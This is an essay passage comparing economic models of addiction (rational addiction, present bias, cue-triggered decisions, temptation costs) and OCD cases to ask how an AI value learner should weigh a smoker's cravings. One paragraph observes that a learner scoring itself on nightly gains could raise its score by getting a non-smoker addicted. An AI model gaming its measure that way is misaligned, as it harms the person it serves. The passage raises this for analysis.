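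### Addicted, consistent and unhappy

Critics of an earlier version of the theory objected that it makes addicts happy, while real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because an event such as a divorce or the loss of a job has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone kept the drug from them.

The reply depends on the difference between how good an evening is and how much a cigarette improves it. Suppose Mara's evenings have the following values, after subtracting the full price of any cigarette.

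| | Evening without a cigarette | Evening with a cigarette | Gain from smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she had never smoked | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| With her present stock | 5 | 6 | +1 |

Whatever she does tonight, she is worse off than if she had never smoked, but with her present stock she is better off smoking. She regrets the difference between the rows, but tonight she can choose only between two figures in the same row.

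A temporary hardship can lead someone to start using a drug even if they foresee the addiction. Becker and Murphy describe a soldier under extraordinary stress in Vietnam, for whom a drug is worth more than usual. He uses it, his stock rises past the tipping point, and when the stress ends, his best plan from there is to continue. They concede that most addicted veterans gave up drugs after coming home, though many did not. In the model the soldier made no mistake, since he weighed the risk of a lasting habit against relief when he badly needed it.

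The theory also explains Mara's morning remark. When a habit is harmful, each unit of S lowers later utility, so she would always prefer a smaller stock, and "I wish I did not want cigarettes" is a fair way to say so. The theory explains the fee too, since Becker and Murphy's planner spends money on shrinking the stock while she goes on consuming, and spends more when the stock is larger. They think failed attempts to quit are also normal, because smokers don't know in advance which method will make stopping less painful. They compare heavy smokers who say they want to quit but cannot to single people who say the same about marrying. In their view, both will make the change once they find a way for its benefits to exceed the costs of adjusting.

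Defenders of rational addiction can't explain every kind of self-restraint this way. A consistent planner would carry out her plan anyway, so she gains nothing from an arrangement that only removes her later options. If people pay for such arrangements, that is a problem for the theory.

### Counting the same harm twice

On this reading, a learner that multiplied Mara's craving by 0.5 would count the same harm twice. One reason she wishes she were free of the craving is that each cigarette adds to a stock that harms her later, and her full price of 2 already includes 1.5 for that harm. The discount would turn a gain of 3 − 2 = 1 into a loss of 0.5. A separate penalty on purchases that feed the addiction would also be double counting, because the full price covers that effect too.

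George, who argued that markets can give people preferences they would rather not have, would object that the habit has changed what Mara prefers. In Becker and Murphy's model, the habit changes only her stock. Her preferences over smoking, other goods and stocks stay the same throughout her life, so there are no earlier, better preferences for a learner to restore.

The argument assumes that the cigarette is worth 3 to Mara and that its full harm to her is 2. Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing casts doubt on the first figure, and the second is too low if she gives the later harm less weight in the evening than she would in a calm moment. Becker and Murphy's definition of a rational person rules out both possibilities, but a learner cannot rely on that definition until it has evidence that Mara meets it.

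If she does meet it, the case for government intervention depends on harm to other people. The Cato Institute's *smoking internalities* explains the standard economic view that fully informed, forward-looking smokers trade present gains against future costs, and that addiction only adds another cost to the calculation. Gruber and Koszegi (2002) write in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* that the government's "only role" in this framework is to correct external costs.

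Suppose Mara's smoke does 0.5 of harm to her flatmate each evening. A tax of 0.5 raises the full price to 2.5, and she still smokes, since the cigarette is worth more to her than the damage to both of them. A tax of 1.5, set to protect Mara from herself, raises the full price to 3.5, and she stops. She loses her net gain of 1 and the flatmate is spared 0.5 of harm, so together they are 0.5 worse off. The larger tax might do her good if her smoking were a mistake, but the model rules out that kind of mistake.

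### Prices, announcements and milk

The theory predicts that if Mara learns cigarettes will cost more next year, she will smoke less now, because she expects to smoke less later and so has less reason to keep up the habit. A smoker who ignored the future would not cut back until the price rose.

Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the average American smoked 34 per cent fewer cigarettes than otherwise expected. They also note that the share of men aged 21 to 24 who smoked fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975. These figures are hard to explain if smokers ignored the future completely, since the harms the report described were years away. But smokers who gave those harms half the weight they deserved would also have cut down when they learned of them.

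Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested the theory directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* by looking at whether past and future cigarette prices affect how much people smoke now. They found that lower past or future prices go with more smoking in the present, as the theory predicts. The long-run response to a price change was almost twice the short-run response, which also fits the theory, because a price rise reduces smoking a little at first and then more as the stock shrinks. But a short-sighted smoker with a habit would show the same delayed effect, so the effect of future prices is the most important evidence.

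Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard version of the test to other goods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appear to be rationally addictive. This is partly because the test relates consumption in one year to consumption in the years before and after, and counts a link with the year after as a sign of foresight. Suppose people drink an average of 100 litres of milk one year, 98 the next and 96 the year after. The middle figure is the average of the other two, so together they predict it perfectly, even though nobody is planning anything.

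Auld and Grootendorst used simulated data to see when false results of this kind arise. They are likely when consumption in one period closely resembles consumption in the next, or when demand causes even a small part of the variation in prices. Some common statistical choices also produce them. Dragone and Raggi, who call the result the milk addiction paradox, link it to data that add together many people's consumption. Because of these problems, such data often cannot show that smokers plan for the future, even if they do.

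A better test uses cigarette tax rises that US states have passed but not yet brought into force. Prices have not changed yet, so any fall in smoking must come from what people expect. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* compares monthly cigarette consumption with the dates of these laws. It finds that the earlier price results are very fragile, but it also finds strong evidence that smoking falls once a state announces a tax rise. So smokers look ahead, at least to some extent.

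Evidence that smokers cut down before an expected tax rise is not enough to support the welfare conclusion. Gruber and Koszegi argue that the evidence fits people with present bias, who give extra weight to whatever comes now, at least as well as it fits consistent planners. A present-biased smoker can also anticipate a tax rise and cut down early. Both theories predict the same fall in smoking, but only Becker and Murphy's implies that the remaining cigarettes are worth their price and the harm to the smoker. People may also fail to notice habits forming. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found signs that social media users are inattentive to habit formation.

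### What economists make of the theory

In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2009), the economist Ole Røgeberg argues that there are theoretical and empirical reasons to think the rational addiction model fails to reflect the welfare of real people. He blames the theory's standing on economists who do not apply the relevant criteria when they judge such claims about welfare.

The milk result shows why the criteria should differ. An equation could forecast milk sales very well and still be wrong about why people drink milk. Such an error needn't matter to a tax office predicting revenue, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether smoking is good for Mara, because the answer depends on whether the costs in the model are the ones she actually weighs.

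Economists who have worked on the theory share some of these doubts. For *Rational addiction theory* (2009), Melberg surveyed academics who had written about it. A majority called the literature a success story that demonstrates the power of economic reasoning, but also thought the empirical evidence weak. They disagreed about what evidence would validate the theory and what policies follow from it, though most said it has valuable real-world implications. People who choose to publish on a theory probably think better of it than their colleagues do, so their low opinion of the evidence deserves more weight than their praise. In the published version of the survey, *Rational addiction theory* (2010), Melberg and Røgeberg warn that policy makers need to know if researchers regard the literature as an intellectual game, so that they do not base policy on misleading models.

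*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) remains a standard reference. EconPapers lists 1,496 citations of it, and later economists have extended its model to fit more patterns of consumption. A retrospective in the *Addiction Classics* series calls this work a success as a contribution to rational choice theory, with possible statistical uses. It also finds several reasons to dismiss the theory as an explanation of real addiction and as a way of assessing addicts' welfare, which is what a value learner would use it for.

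### A reward model built on the theory

A learner that accepted the theory would put cigarettes on Mara's shopping list. If her craving grew from 3 to 5 while the full price stayed at 2, it would add them more confidently, because her gain would have grown from 1 to 3. It would also take her wish to quit into account. She wants a smaller stock, so the learner should buy nicotine patches or another treatment whenever the treatment costs less than the resulting reduction is worth to her. Her order might include both cigarettes and patches, and under the theory neither would be an error.

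A learner would have difficulty working out what a smaller stock is worth to her. From her choices on a given evening, it can infer only the gain from smoking, +1 in the table above, and not the fall from 10 to 5 in what an evening without a cigarette is worth. A learner that scored itself on nightly gains could raise its score by getting a non-smoker addicted. Her gain from each cigarette would rise from −1 to +1, but the value of her evenings would fall from 10 to 6. Becker and Murphy's calculation would account for this harm, since the planner counts the damage done by the stock. The learner needs evidence of that damage beyond nightly choices. Mara's fee is some evidence, because she would not have paid it unless she expected a smaller stock to be worth at least that much.

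A deeper difficulty is that a high enough discount rate will account for any neglect of the future, so a learner that assumes a person is rational never has to conclude that she is making a mistake. Suppose that smoking tonight costs 0.5 in money and will do 10 units of harm in 20 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, that harm counts for about 5.5 now, and a person with a craving of 3 should abstain. At 15 per cent it counts for about 0.5, and she should smoke. If she smokes, the learner can infer that her discount rate is high.

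Becker and Murphy acknowledge that their definition of rationality allows a person to ignore the future entirely, and they ask whether someone who does so should be called rational. They suggest that a high discount rate might instead reflect a short life expectancy, as in old people, but that would not explain a high rate in someone of 20. The learner could compare Mara's smoking with her other decisions. If she pays into a pension as though her discount rate were 3 per cent, a rate of 15 per cent for cigarettes begins to look like an assumption made only to explain her smoking. The theory does not require this comparison, though, and a learner could always conclude that she cares less about her health than about her savings.

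This would most affect people who seem to look ahead least. Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) estimated cigarette demand separately by age and education, and found that younger and less educated smokers behave much more short-sightedly than older and better educated ones. A learner that treated their behaviour as a record of their preferences would give future illness less weight when shopping for a 20-year-old smoker than for a 50-year-old, although the younger smoker has more years to lose.

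## The case for correcting mistakes instead: behavioural accounts of addiction

Under rational addiction theory, a smoker can be unhappy and regretful, but she cannot choose badly by her own standards. Several economists have kept the theory's idea that past smoking increases the desire to smoke, but dropped its assumption that smokers follow a consistent plan. In their models, a craving sometimes leads a person into a mistake, meaning a choice that goes against her own preferences, and this gives a value learner a different reason to discount the craving. Mara's wish to be rid of her craving then matters only as evidence that she may be making a mistake.

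The learner now needs to know what kind of mistake Mara makes and how large it is, more than how firmly she disowns the craving. The models differ on the kind of mistake, and which model is right determines whether making cigarettes harder to get would help or harm her.

### Extra weight on the present

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Koszegi built one of these models in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, the 2001 article in which they also tested smokers' foresight with announced tax rises. They keep Becker and Murphy's stock of past smoking and change only the way the smoker weighs time. Ordinary discounting multiplies the value of each later period by one more factor d, so the trade-off between Tuesday and Wednesday looks the same from Monday as it does from the week before. A person who discounts like this has no reason to reverse a plan. Present bias adds a second factor, b, to everything that is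 not happening now:

value at time t = U(t) + b × [d × U(t+1) + d² × U(t+2) + …]

U is how good each period is for her. When b is 1, this is ordinary discounting. When b is below 1, she gives the present extra weight, and when tomorrow comes, she will give that day extra weight too.

Suppose that a cigarette gives Mara pleasure worth 3 while she smokes it and does her harm worth 4 later, and that d is 1 and b is 0.5. This is a stronger bias than most of the psychological estimates that Gruber and Koszegi cite, but it makes the arithmetic easy. In the evening, she values the cigarette at 3 − 0.5 × 4 = +1, and she smokes. The day before, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so she values the same cigarette at 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5 and plans to abstain. Without the bias, the cigarette is worth 3 − 4 = −1. Each time she smokes, she loses 1 by a valuation she would apply to any evening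 except the present one.

On this account, the 2 against smoking could be how a later harm of 4 feels to her in the evening.

### Correcting the cost or shrinking the craving

A learner that corrects for the bias leaves Mara's craving at its full strength of 3 and restores the cost to 4. A learner that discounts cravings she disowns leaves the cost at 2 and multiplies the craving by w. At w = 0.5 both learners leave cigarettes off her shopping list, but at w = 0.8 the discounting learner buys them and the correcting learner does not.

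The difference matters more for people other than Mara. The smokers below all feel a pull of 3 and come out at +1 in the evening, so they would behave alike. The embarrassed smoker finds his craving vulgar and would like to lose it, but he weighs its downsides accurately. The contented smoker is fond of his craving, yet night after night he fails to keep to the number of cigarettes he planned.

| Smoker | Later cost | b | Value planned a day ahead | Disowns the craving? | Discounting learner (w = 0.5 if disowned) | Correcting learner |
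|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes | −0.5, leaves them off | −1, leaves them off |
| Embarrassed smoker | 2 | 1 | +1 | Yes | −0.5, leaves them off | +1, buys |
| Contented smoker | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | No | +1, buys | −1, leaves them off |

Discounting treats the embarrassed smoker and Mara the same way, but the correction distinguishes between them. The learner could tell them apart by comparing what each orders a day ahead with what each asks for on the night, without using anything they say about their cravings.

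### How good is the evidence for present bias?

Smokers often say they will stop and then do not, as a present-biased person unaware of the bias would. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* distinguishes naive smokers, who expect to carry out today's plan tomorrow, from sophisticated ones, who know they will be tempted again and plan around it. Teenage smokers look naive, since 56 per cent of American high school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who predicted they would have stopped were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who predicted they would still be smoking.

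Becker and Murphy explained failed attempts to quit as smokers' search for a method that suits them. Gruber and Koszegi find it implausible that people would need so many attempts to learn what quitting is like. Of the 46 million American smokers in 1993, 38 million had tried to stop at some point. The average smoker tried once every eight and a half months, and 54 per cent of serious attempts failed within a week.

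The kind of help people pay for would be better evidence. A consistent planner might well buy a quitting aid, such as a nicotine patch, because it makes abstaining less unpleasant. But she would have no use for a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises her own later choices. Smokers do use such devices. They bet with friends that they will stop, or announce that they are quitting so that smoking would embarrass them. In one experiment, subjects tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit.

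Mara's non-refundable fee is closer to a quitting aid than to a commitment device, because she loses the same amount whether or not she smokes. The learner could infer much more from a deposit that she forfeited if she smoked.

Gruber and Koszegi concede that they have not proved that smokers are present-biased. In their model, the difference between smokers' responses to a price rise one month away and to one two months away would reveal b. But their single estimate for all the months between a law's passing and its taking effect was only 2.3 times its standard error, so they could not measure the response in each month precisely enough to compare them. A learner that watched Mara's purchases and the shop's prices would face the same difficulty, with data from one smoker instead of a country.

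### A tax for the smoker's own sake

If smokers are present-biased, a tax can help them even when it does nothing for anyone else. Mara's bias makes her count only 2 of a later harm of 4, so a tax of 2 paid on the spot brings her evening balance to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, the same as the unbiased balance of 3 − 4. A learner that adds the missing 2 to its estimate of the harm makes the same correction without collecting any money.

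The real calculation has to allow for habit. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* derives this tax per pack for a sophisticated smoker:

tax = (1 − b) × H × [1 − d(1 − m)(1 + k)] / [1 − d(1 − m)(1 + (1 − b)k)]

H is the later harm that a pack does, m is the share of the habit stock that wears off each month, and k is how much an extra unit of stock adds to present smoking. The factor after H is below 1 when smoking is habit-forming, so the tax is smaller than the harm that the bias leads the smoker to ignore. A sophisticated smoker already smokes a little less tonight to restrain herself next month, so the tax only has to correct the rest.

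For H, Gruber and Koszegi count only early death. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, and the estimates used in the paper value a year at the end of a smoker's life at about $99,000, which makes H $30.45 a pack. That is around 100 times the usual estimates of the harm smoking does to other people. With b at 0.9 a month, m at 0.6 and k at 0.7, the formula gives a tax of about $1.70. Most other plausible values give a higher tax. A few give a lower one, but the lowest results depend on smoking adjusting to price changes much more slowly than it does. Gruber and Koszegi settle on a tax of at least a dollar a pack, at a time when state and federal taxes together averaged 65 cents.

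The one-dollar figure is cautious in some respects. It ignores coughing, illness and every other harm short of death, and a b of 0.9 is a milder bias than most of the psychological evidence suggests. But Gruber and Koszegi assumed that value instead of estimating it from smokers' behaviour, and at b = 0.95 the same formula gives about 83 cents instead of $1.70. Because the harm is so large, even a slight bias justifies a substantial tax, and a slight error in b changes the tax a lot.

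Naive smokers need more help on this account, because they misjudge their own future behaviour as well as undervaluing the future. A naive smoker who says that one cigarette will do no harm would be right if she went on to smoke as little as she intends. Gruber and Koszegi therefore suggest cautious paternalism towards people who recognise their problem and firmer paternalism towards those who do not. A learner that discounts disowned cravings would do almost the reverse, because people who do not recognise their problem are the least likely to complain of their cravings.

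### Cues and the hot mode

Present bias would affect Mara's savings and housework as well as her smoking. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, look instead for something specific to addictive drugs. They start from the premises that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience with a drug sensitises a person to cues that trigger the mistake, and that addicts understand this and try to manage it. The smell of smoke outside a bar is one such cue.

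In the model, a person is at any moment in one of two modes. In the cold mode she picks the option she most prefers. In the hot mode, which a cue can bring on and which soon passes, she takes the drug whatever she prefers. The more she has used in the past, the more easily a cue sets off the hot mode. Her past use determines her level of addiction, s, and Bernheim and Rangel write the value V of being at a given level as follows (with simpler letters than theirs):

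V(s) = the best available value of u + p × e + d × [(1 − p) × V(s − 1) + p × V(s + 1)]

She chooses among going where the drug is, staying away and entering rehabilitation. For each option, u is how good the evening is apart from the drug, e is the extra enjoyment the drug gives, and p is the chance that she uses it. If she means to smoke, p is 1. If she goes out and means to abstain, p is the chance that a cue triggers the hot mode. In rehabilitation, p is 0. Smoking moves her up a level and abstaining moves her down one.

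In the cold mode she smokes only if the enjoyment is worth more than the later difference that one cigarette makes:

e > d × [V(s − 1) − V(s + 1)]

If Mara's enjoyment is 3 and the right-hand side is 4, cold-mode Mara never plans a cigarette. The 8 evenings in 10 when she smokes are then all hot-mode mistakes, each with a net loss of 1, so an evening among smokers has an expected loss of 0.8. In their simulations, Bernheim and Rangel assume that staying away from cues halves the chance of unwanted use, which would cut Mara's expected loss to 0.4. Staying in is therefore better for her unless the evening out is more than 0.4 better in other ways.

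In this model, the enjoyment of a cigarette counts at its full value, and the learner should count it that way too. But it should not treat a hot-mode purchase as evidence that the enjoyment outweighs the drawbacks. It can also help Mara, without refusing her anything, by not showing her the cigarette page when she opens the shopping list.

The hard part is telling which purchases are mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, stress that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake. When they simulate a substance like cigarettes, they assume that the chance of cue-triggered use never exceeds 25 per cent a week. The simulated smoker mostly smokes on purpose until he is about halfway up the scale of addiction, when the damage to his health leads him to try to stop. On those assumptions, a learner should take a young smoker's purchases more or less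 at face value. But the assumptions are illustrative rather than measured, and the simulated smoker barely responds to prices, which Bernheim and Rangel think is probably unrealistic.

Other economists have since extended the approach. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that the original model does not explicitly deal with addicts who recover naturally, although natural recovery is common. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* presents a more general model of sudden reversals and gives conditions that an observer could test only by combining data on choices with other kinds of data. For Mara, the other data might be a record of where she was and what she had just seen when she placed each order.

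Bernheim and Rangel also disagree with Gruber and Koszegi about taxes. Someone in the hot mode buys the drug at any price, so a tax does not prevent that purchase and leaves them less money for everything else. The tax takes the most from people with the worst addictions, who in the model have already lost income through poor health and missed work. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that even when people use a drug to excess, taxing it can do more harm than good.

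### Wanting and liking

The idea of a hot mode is plausible only if the brain can produce a drive to take a drug that is out of proportion to what the drug offers. Bernheim and Rangel draw support for this from the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who distinguish wanting, the pull towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Under their incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system over-responsive to the drug and its cues, without necessarily increasing liking.

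This system releases dopamine, a chemical messenger. In experiments, often with monkeys, a cue preceded a reward by a few seconds. The system at first responded to the reward, but after enough trials it responded to the cue instead, and more strongly when the cue signalled a larger reward. The system learns to respond to cues for ordinary goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure the goods give. Addictive drugs trigger dopamine release directly, so the system learns a response to their cues that is far out of proportion to the pleasure the drugs give.

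Other experiments separated wanting from liking. Researchers used rats' facial expressions to judge how much they liked sweet and sour tastes, and neither stimulating nor suppressing the dopamine system changed those expressions. Injecting amphetamine into one part of the system made rats want more without making them like more. The human evidence that Bernheim and Rangel report is more limited. Blocking dopamine in people who used amphetamine or nicotine did not change the pleasure they reported from the drug.

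This is good evidence that wanting and liking depend on different processes, but weaker evidence about how much they differ in a particular smoker. Rats are also a poor guide to how strongly wanting controls what a person does. Rats that can give themselves cocaine ignore food and keep taking the drug until they die, whereas severely addicted people sometimes abstain for long periods. Bernheim and Rangel attribute the difference to people's ability to override an impulse by thinking about its consequences.

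Bernheim and Rangel interpret the dopamine response as a forecast of pleasure that drugs corrupt, though they note that this wording is their own and not the neuroscientists'. The interpretation matters because a wrong forecast is plainly a mistake. Suppose Mara feels a pull of 3 towards a cigarette that gives her only 1.5 of pleasure. A learner that inferred its numbers from her choices would record 3 and would need to multiply by 0.5 to correct it. Setting w to 0.5 would give the same result, but the 0.5 here is the ratio of liking to wanting and doesn't depend on whether she disowns the craving. Someone who embraced an equally misleading pull would get the same correction. The learner would have to measure liking separately, perhaps by asking her soon after she has smoked how good it was, and people may not report their pleasures accurately.

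### Temptation as a cost

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer deny that smokers of this kind choose mistakenly at all. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Harmful Addiction*, propose that people dislike being tempted, and that resisting costs them something even when they succeed. In a simplified notation, the value of an evening is:

the largest C + T among her options − the largest T among her options

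C is what an option, including its effects on later evenings, would be worth to her if she had no alternative. T is how tempting it is. She chooses the option with the highest C + T, and the last term is what she loses by having the most tempting option within reach. In this model, a choice is compulsive if it differs from the one she would have made by committing herself beforehand, which is a narrower and more technical meaning than the clinical one. A drug is addictive if consuming it makes later choices more compulsive, which in the formula means that T rises with past use.

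Suppose abstaining has a C and a T of 0, and a cigarette has a C of −1 and a T of 2. With cigarettes in the flat, smoking scores −1 + 2 = +1, so Mara smokes, and the evening is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to her. If she held out, it would be worth 0 − 2 = −2. If no cigarettes were available, it would be worth 0. Her behaviour is the same as under present bias, where she also smoked by a margin of 1 and lost 1 by her long-run valuation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, claim more generally that in finite settings their model covers all the behaviour that present-bias models produce.

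The two accounts differ sharply over what helps her. If the price of a cigarette rises by 1.5, she will abstain under either account.

| | Present bias | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention: she smokes | −1 | −1 |
| Price up by 1.5: she abstains | 0 | −2 |
| No cigarettes within reach | 0 | 0 |

If the smoker has present bias, the price rise keeps her from making a choice that is bad for her. On the temptation account, it leaves the cigarette as tempting as before and pushes her to resist it when she had sensibly decided that resisting was not worth the effort. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if the government hands the revenue back, the tax cannot leave her better off. Without the tax, she could also have afforded the plan she chooses under it, and the tax does not remove the most tempting option. A ban can leave her better off because it removes the temptation. They accept that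 a tax could help if temptation were specified differently, and treat the choice between specifications as an empirical matter.

Temptation also gives people a reason to want restraint even when it would not change what they do. If T were only 0.5, Mara would abstain with cigarettes in the flat, but the effort of resisting would still leave her 0.5 worse off. Clearing them out would spare her that effort, and a learner that measured its help by the number of cigarettes she smoked would record no benefit.

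Leaving cigarettes off the shopping list can work like a ban or like a higher price, depending on how far Mara lives from a shop. If she lives far from any shop, she can't get cigarettes, and she gains 1 on either account. If there is a tobacconist downstairs, she only has to walk there as well as pay. A present-biased Mara might be better off for having to walk, but a tempted Mara would spend the evening thinking about it.

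Opinion polls are one way to test the models against each other. A sophisticated present-biased smoker should vote for a tax that starts tomorrow, while a smoker who fits Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation model should vote against it. In a February 2002 poll of Connecticut voters on a 61-cent rise in the cigarette tax, 66 per cent of smokers were opposed and 32 per cent in favour, while 19 per cent of non-smokers were opposed and 78 per cent in favour. Gul and Pesendorfer take this as a sign that many smokers do not expect the tax to do them good. But the poll is not strong evidence for their own model, because rational addicts would also vote against the tax, and so might naive smokers who expect to quit soon anyway or do not think they need the help.

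They also mention contrary evidence from Gruber and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that smokers were happier after cigarette taxes had gone up. Gul and Pesendorfer reply with a comparison to surgery. If a government forced everyone to have a painful operation with a small benefit, later surveys would find people happier, because the pain would be over and the benefit would remain. The operation might still not have been worth having. This is a fair reply for smokers who quit and are past withdrawal. It works less well for those who kept smoking, since they are still paying the tax when surveyed.

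### What does a smoker lose by stopping?

People who stop smoking because of a government rule gain health but lose the enjoyment of smoking. To weigh the rule's costs and benefits, the government has to estimate how much of the health gain to subtract for the lost enjoyment, and these models disagree about that amount.

The deduction for Mara varies widely with the explanation for her smoking. Suppose she is a consistent planner who smokes because 3 of enjoyment outweighs 2 of cost. Stopping her saves the 2 but loses the 3, so the deduction is 150 per cent of the gain and the rule makes her worse off. If she is present-biased and the true cost is 4, the deduction is 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. If her pull of 3 also yields only 1.5 of pleasure, the deduction falls to about 38 per cent. For some results, Gul and Pesendorfer use a simpler version of their model, in which a drug adds nothing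 to what a person would choose if she could commit herself. That version implies no deduction for a ban that removed all temptation.

All of these figures are consistent with a woman who smokes on 8 evenings in 10. A rule that raises the price of smoking or makes it inconvenient would complicate them further, because the people who respond are likely to be those for whom smoking was only just worth it. They lose less enjoyment than the average smoker would, so a government that used the average would subtract too much for lost enjoyment.

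### Who decides which Mara is mistaken?

Present-bias models treat a person as a series of selves with different preferences, so an analyst who calls one of those preferences a bias seems to be taking sides. A Cato Institute essay on Gruber and Koszegi's proposal makes this complaint, although its author says he will not smoke and shares the preference against smoking that they attribute to his future self. He objects to a government acting on that preference for him because he thinks not smoking should be his own free choice.

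Gruber and Koszegi judge welfare by the smoker's long-run preferences, which put no extra weight on the present. They defend this by noting that a smoker voting today on a tax that begins tomorrow would use those same preferences. They also admit that the tax would be somewhat lower if it followed the smoker's wishes on the day it took effect.

A better defence is in one of their footnotes. A small tax makes each of the smoker's selves better off by that self's own biased preferences, so the analyst need not choose among them. A long enough ban would do the same for Mara. Tonight's Mara would lose 1 if she could not smoke tonight, but she values each later evening without a cigarette at +0.5, because she too disapproves of smoking on those evenings. A ban covering tonight and the next three evenings would be worth −1 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5 to her, and a permanent one would be worth more. Tomorrow's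 Mara would make the same calculation. Each evening she would therefore favour such a ban, though she would prefer it to start the next day. This defence supports standing arrangements, but it doesn't license a learner to turn down a single request that she makes tonight.

Gul and Pesendorfer think it is a mistake to divide a person into separate selves. They imagine a smoker who throws out his last packet, then accepts a cigarette while visiting a friend. When the friend's spouse protests that the smoker was trying to quit, the friend replies that only yesterday's self wanted to quit, and today's self is the one visiting. Few people would accept this reply. Gul and Pesendorfer prefer to say that the smoker is one person, who would rather not have been offered the cigarette but found it too hard to refuse. On this view, both choices reveal his welfare, provided that the analyst distinguishes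 choices made with the temptation present from choices made when he can still avoid it.

Gul and Pesendorfer's view leaves no room for paternalism, only for supplying commitment to people who want it. A learner built on it would leave cigarettes off the list if Mara asked in the morning, but not merely because she said she wished she did not want them. This respects her choices more than any other rule considered so far, but it does not help a naive smoker who turns down an offered restraint because she wrongly expects not to need it. They acknowledge that their criterion makes no sense for such people.

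Bernheim and Rangel also reject the idea of competing selves, though Gul and Pesendorfer count the hot and cold modes as another version of it. In Bernheim and Rangel's account, a person has one set of preferences and a decision process that sometimes fails to carry them out. They compare the hot mode to American visitors in London who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. It would be absurd to infer that the visitors prefer looking left, and anyone pulled out of the path of a lorry would be grateful. At the other end of the scale are musical tastes, where liking bad records is no sign of malfunction. They tentatively place addictive substances in between.

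Mara's smoking is less clearly a mistake than the pedestrian's error, because nobody disputes the pedestrian's goal, while Mara enjoys the cigarette. The brain evidence gives a reason to suspect the pull that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of smoking. It cannot settle every case, since someone might like the pull itself, or think that a near pleasure deserves more weight than a distant one. For such a person, b = 0.5 would describe an outlook on life, and a learner that corrected it would be replacing that outlook with its designer's.

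One solution is to apply Armstrong's rule about biases and ask the person whether he agrees he is making a mistake. The learner could show the contented smoker that he orders two cigarettes when he orders a day ahead but five when he orders on the night, and ask which order he wants it to follow. If he picks the smaller, the learner has his permission to correct for present bias, even though he has never disowned his craving and may still be fond of it. If he picks the larger, a learner that kept correcting him would need to justify doing so by some standard other than his own.

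## The case against using disownment as the test

The regress objection is that we need a reason for a wish about a craving to outrank the craving. A more practical objection is that such wishes are often misguided. People disown desires that do them good and embrace drives that are ruining them, so a value learner that discounts whatever a person disowns will discount some good desires and fail to discount some harmful ones. Psychiatry has examples of both mistakes. It also has the case that best suits the disownment test, though that case supports some rival tests equally well.

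### The hand-washer

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive, unwanted thoughts, called obsessions, and feel driven to perform compulsions in response. Suppose a woman washes her hands forty times a day because she keeps thinking that they carry germs that will kill her child. In calm moments she knows her hands are clean. The washing takes three hours a day and cracks her skin, and its only benefit to her is a brief drop in anxiety.

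Clinicians call a symptom like hers ego-dystonic, meaning that it feels alien to the person and at odds with what she wants. An ego-syntonic symptom feels like part of the person and agrees with her aims. Textbooks often illustrate the difference with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, which is a separate condition from obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone with the personality disorder may insist on perfect order at work and think the problem is his colleagues' carelessness.

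A learner that inferred the hand-washer's wants from her behaviour alone would conclude that she loves washing her hands. She would find that absurd, and giving the craving a weight of 0 avoids that conclusion.

But other tests give the same answer. She takes no pleasure in washing, so a learner that counted only what she likes would also ignore the urge. She washes because she overestimates a danger, so a learner that corrected her mistakes would ignore it too. Her disowning the urge is only one of three possible reasons to discount it, and we can't tell from her case which one matters.

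The tests give different results if her illness gets worse. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, clinicians record how much insight a person with OCD has, because some patients recognise that their fears are probably untrue and others are convinced of them. If the hand-washer became convinced that washing keeps her child alive, she might stop wishing the urge away and even take pride in it. Her skin would be just as raw and her dread just as great. Under the disownment test, the weight of the urge would rise from 0 to 1, because she had lost the insight that made her disown it. The other two tests would still disregard the urge.

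### Scrupulosity

In scrupulosity, a form of OCD, the obsessions concern sin or wrongdoing. Someone may repeat a prayer until he has said it with perfect attention, confess the same trivial lie week after week, or drive back along a road to make sure he didn't hit a cyclist.

Some people with scrupulosity recognise it as an illness and hate it. Others experience its urges as their conscience, and for them the disownment test gives the wrong answer. Suppose a scrupulous man lies awake wanting to write another letter of apology and also wanting to let the matter drop. If the learner asks which desire he would like to be moved by, he will probably choose the apology, because he is ashamed of wanting to let the matter drop. The learner would then discount his wish to let it drop.

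Watson's definition of values doesn't obviously help. In a cool moment, the man would put honesty and kindness forward as part of a good life, and he would be sincere. His values are sound, but the letters do little to serve them. He has already apologised, and his friend has forgiven him and would like him to stop. Each reassurance works for a few minutes, and then he wonders whether he described the offence properly. He would never expect anyone else to apologise nine times. (People who ask a chatbot for reassurance can get into the same cycle.)

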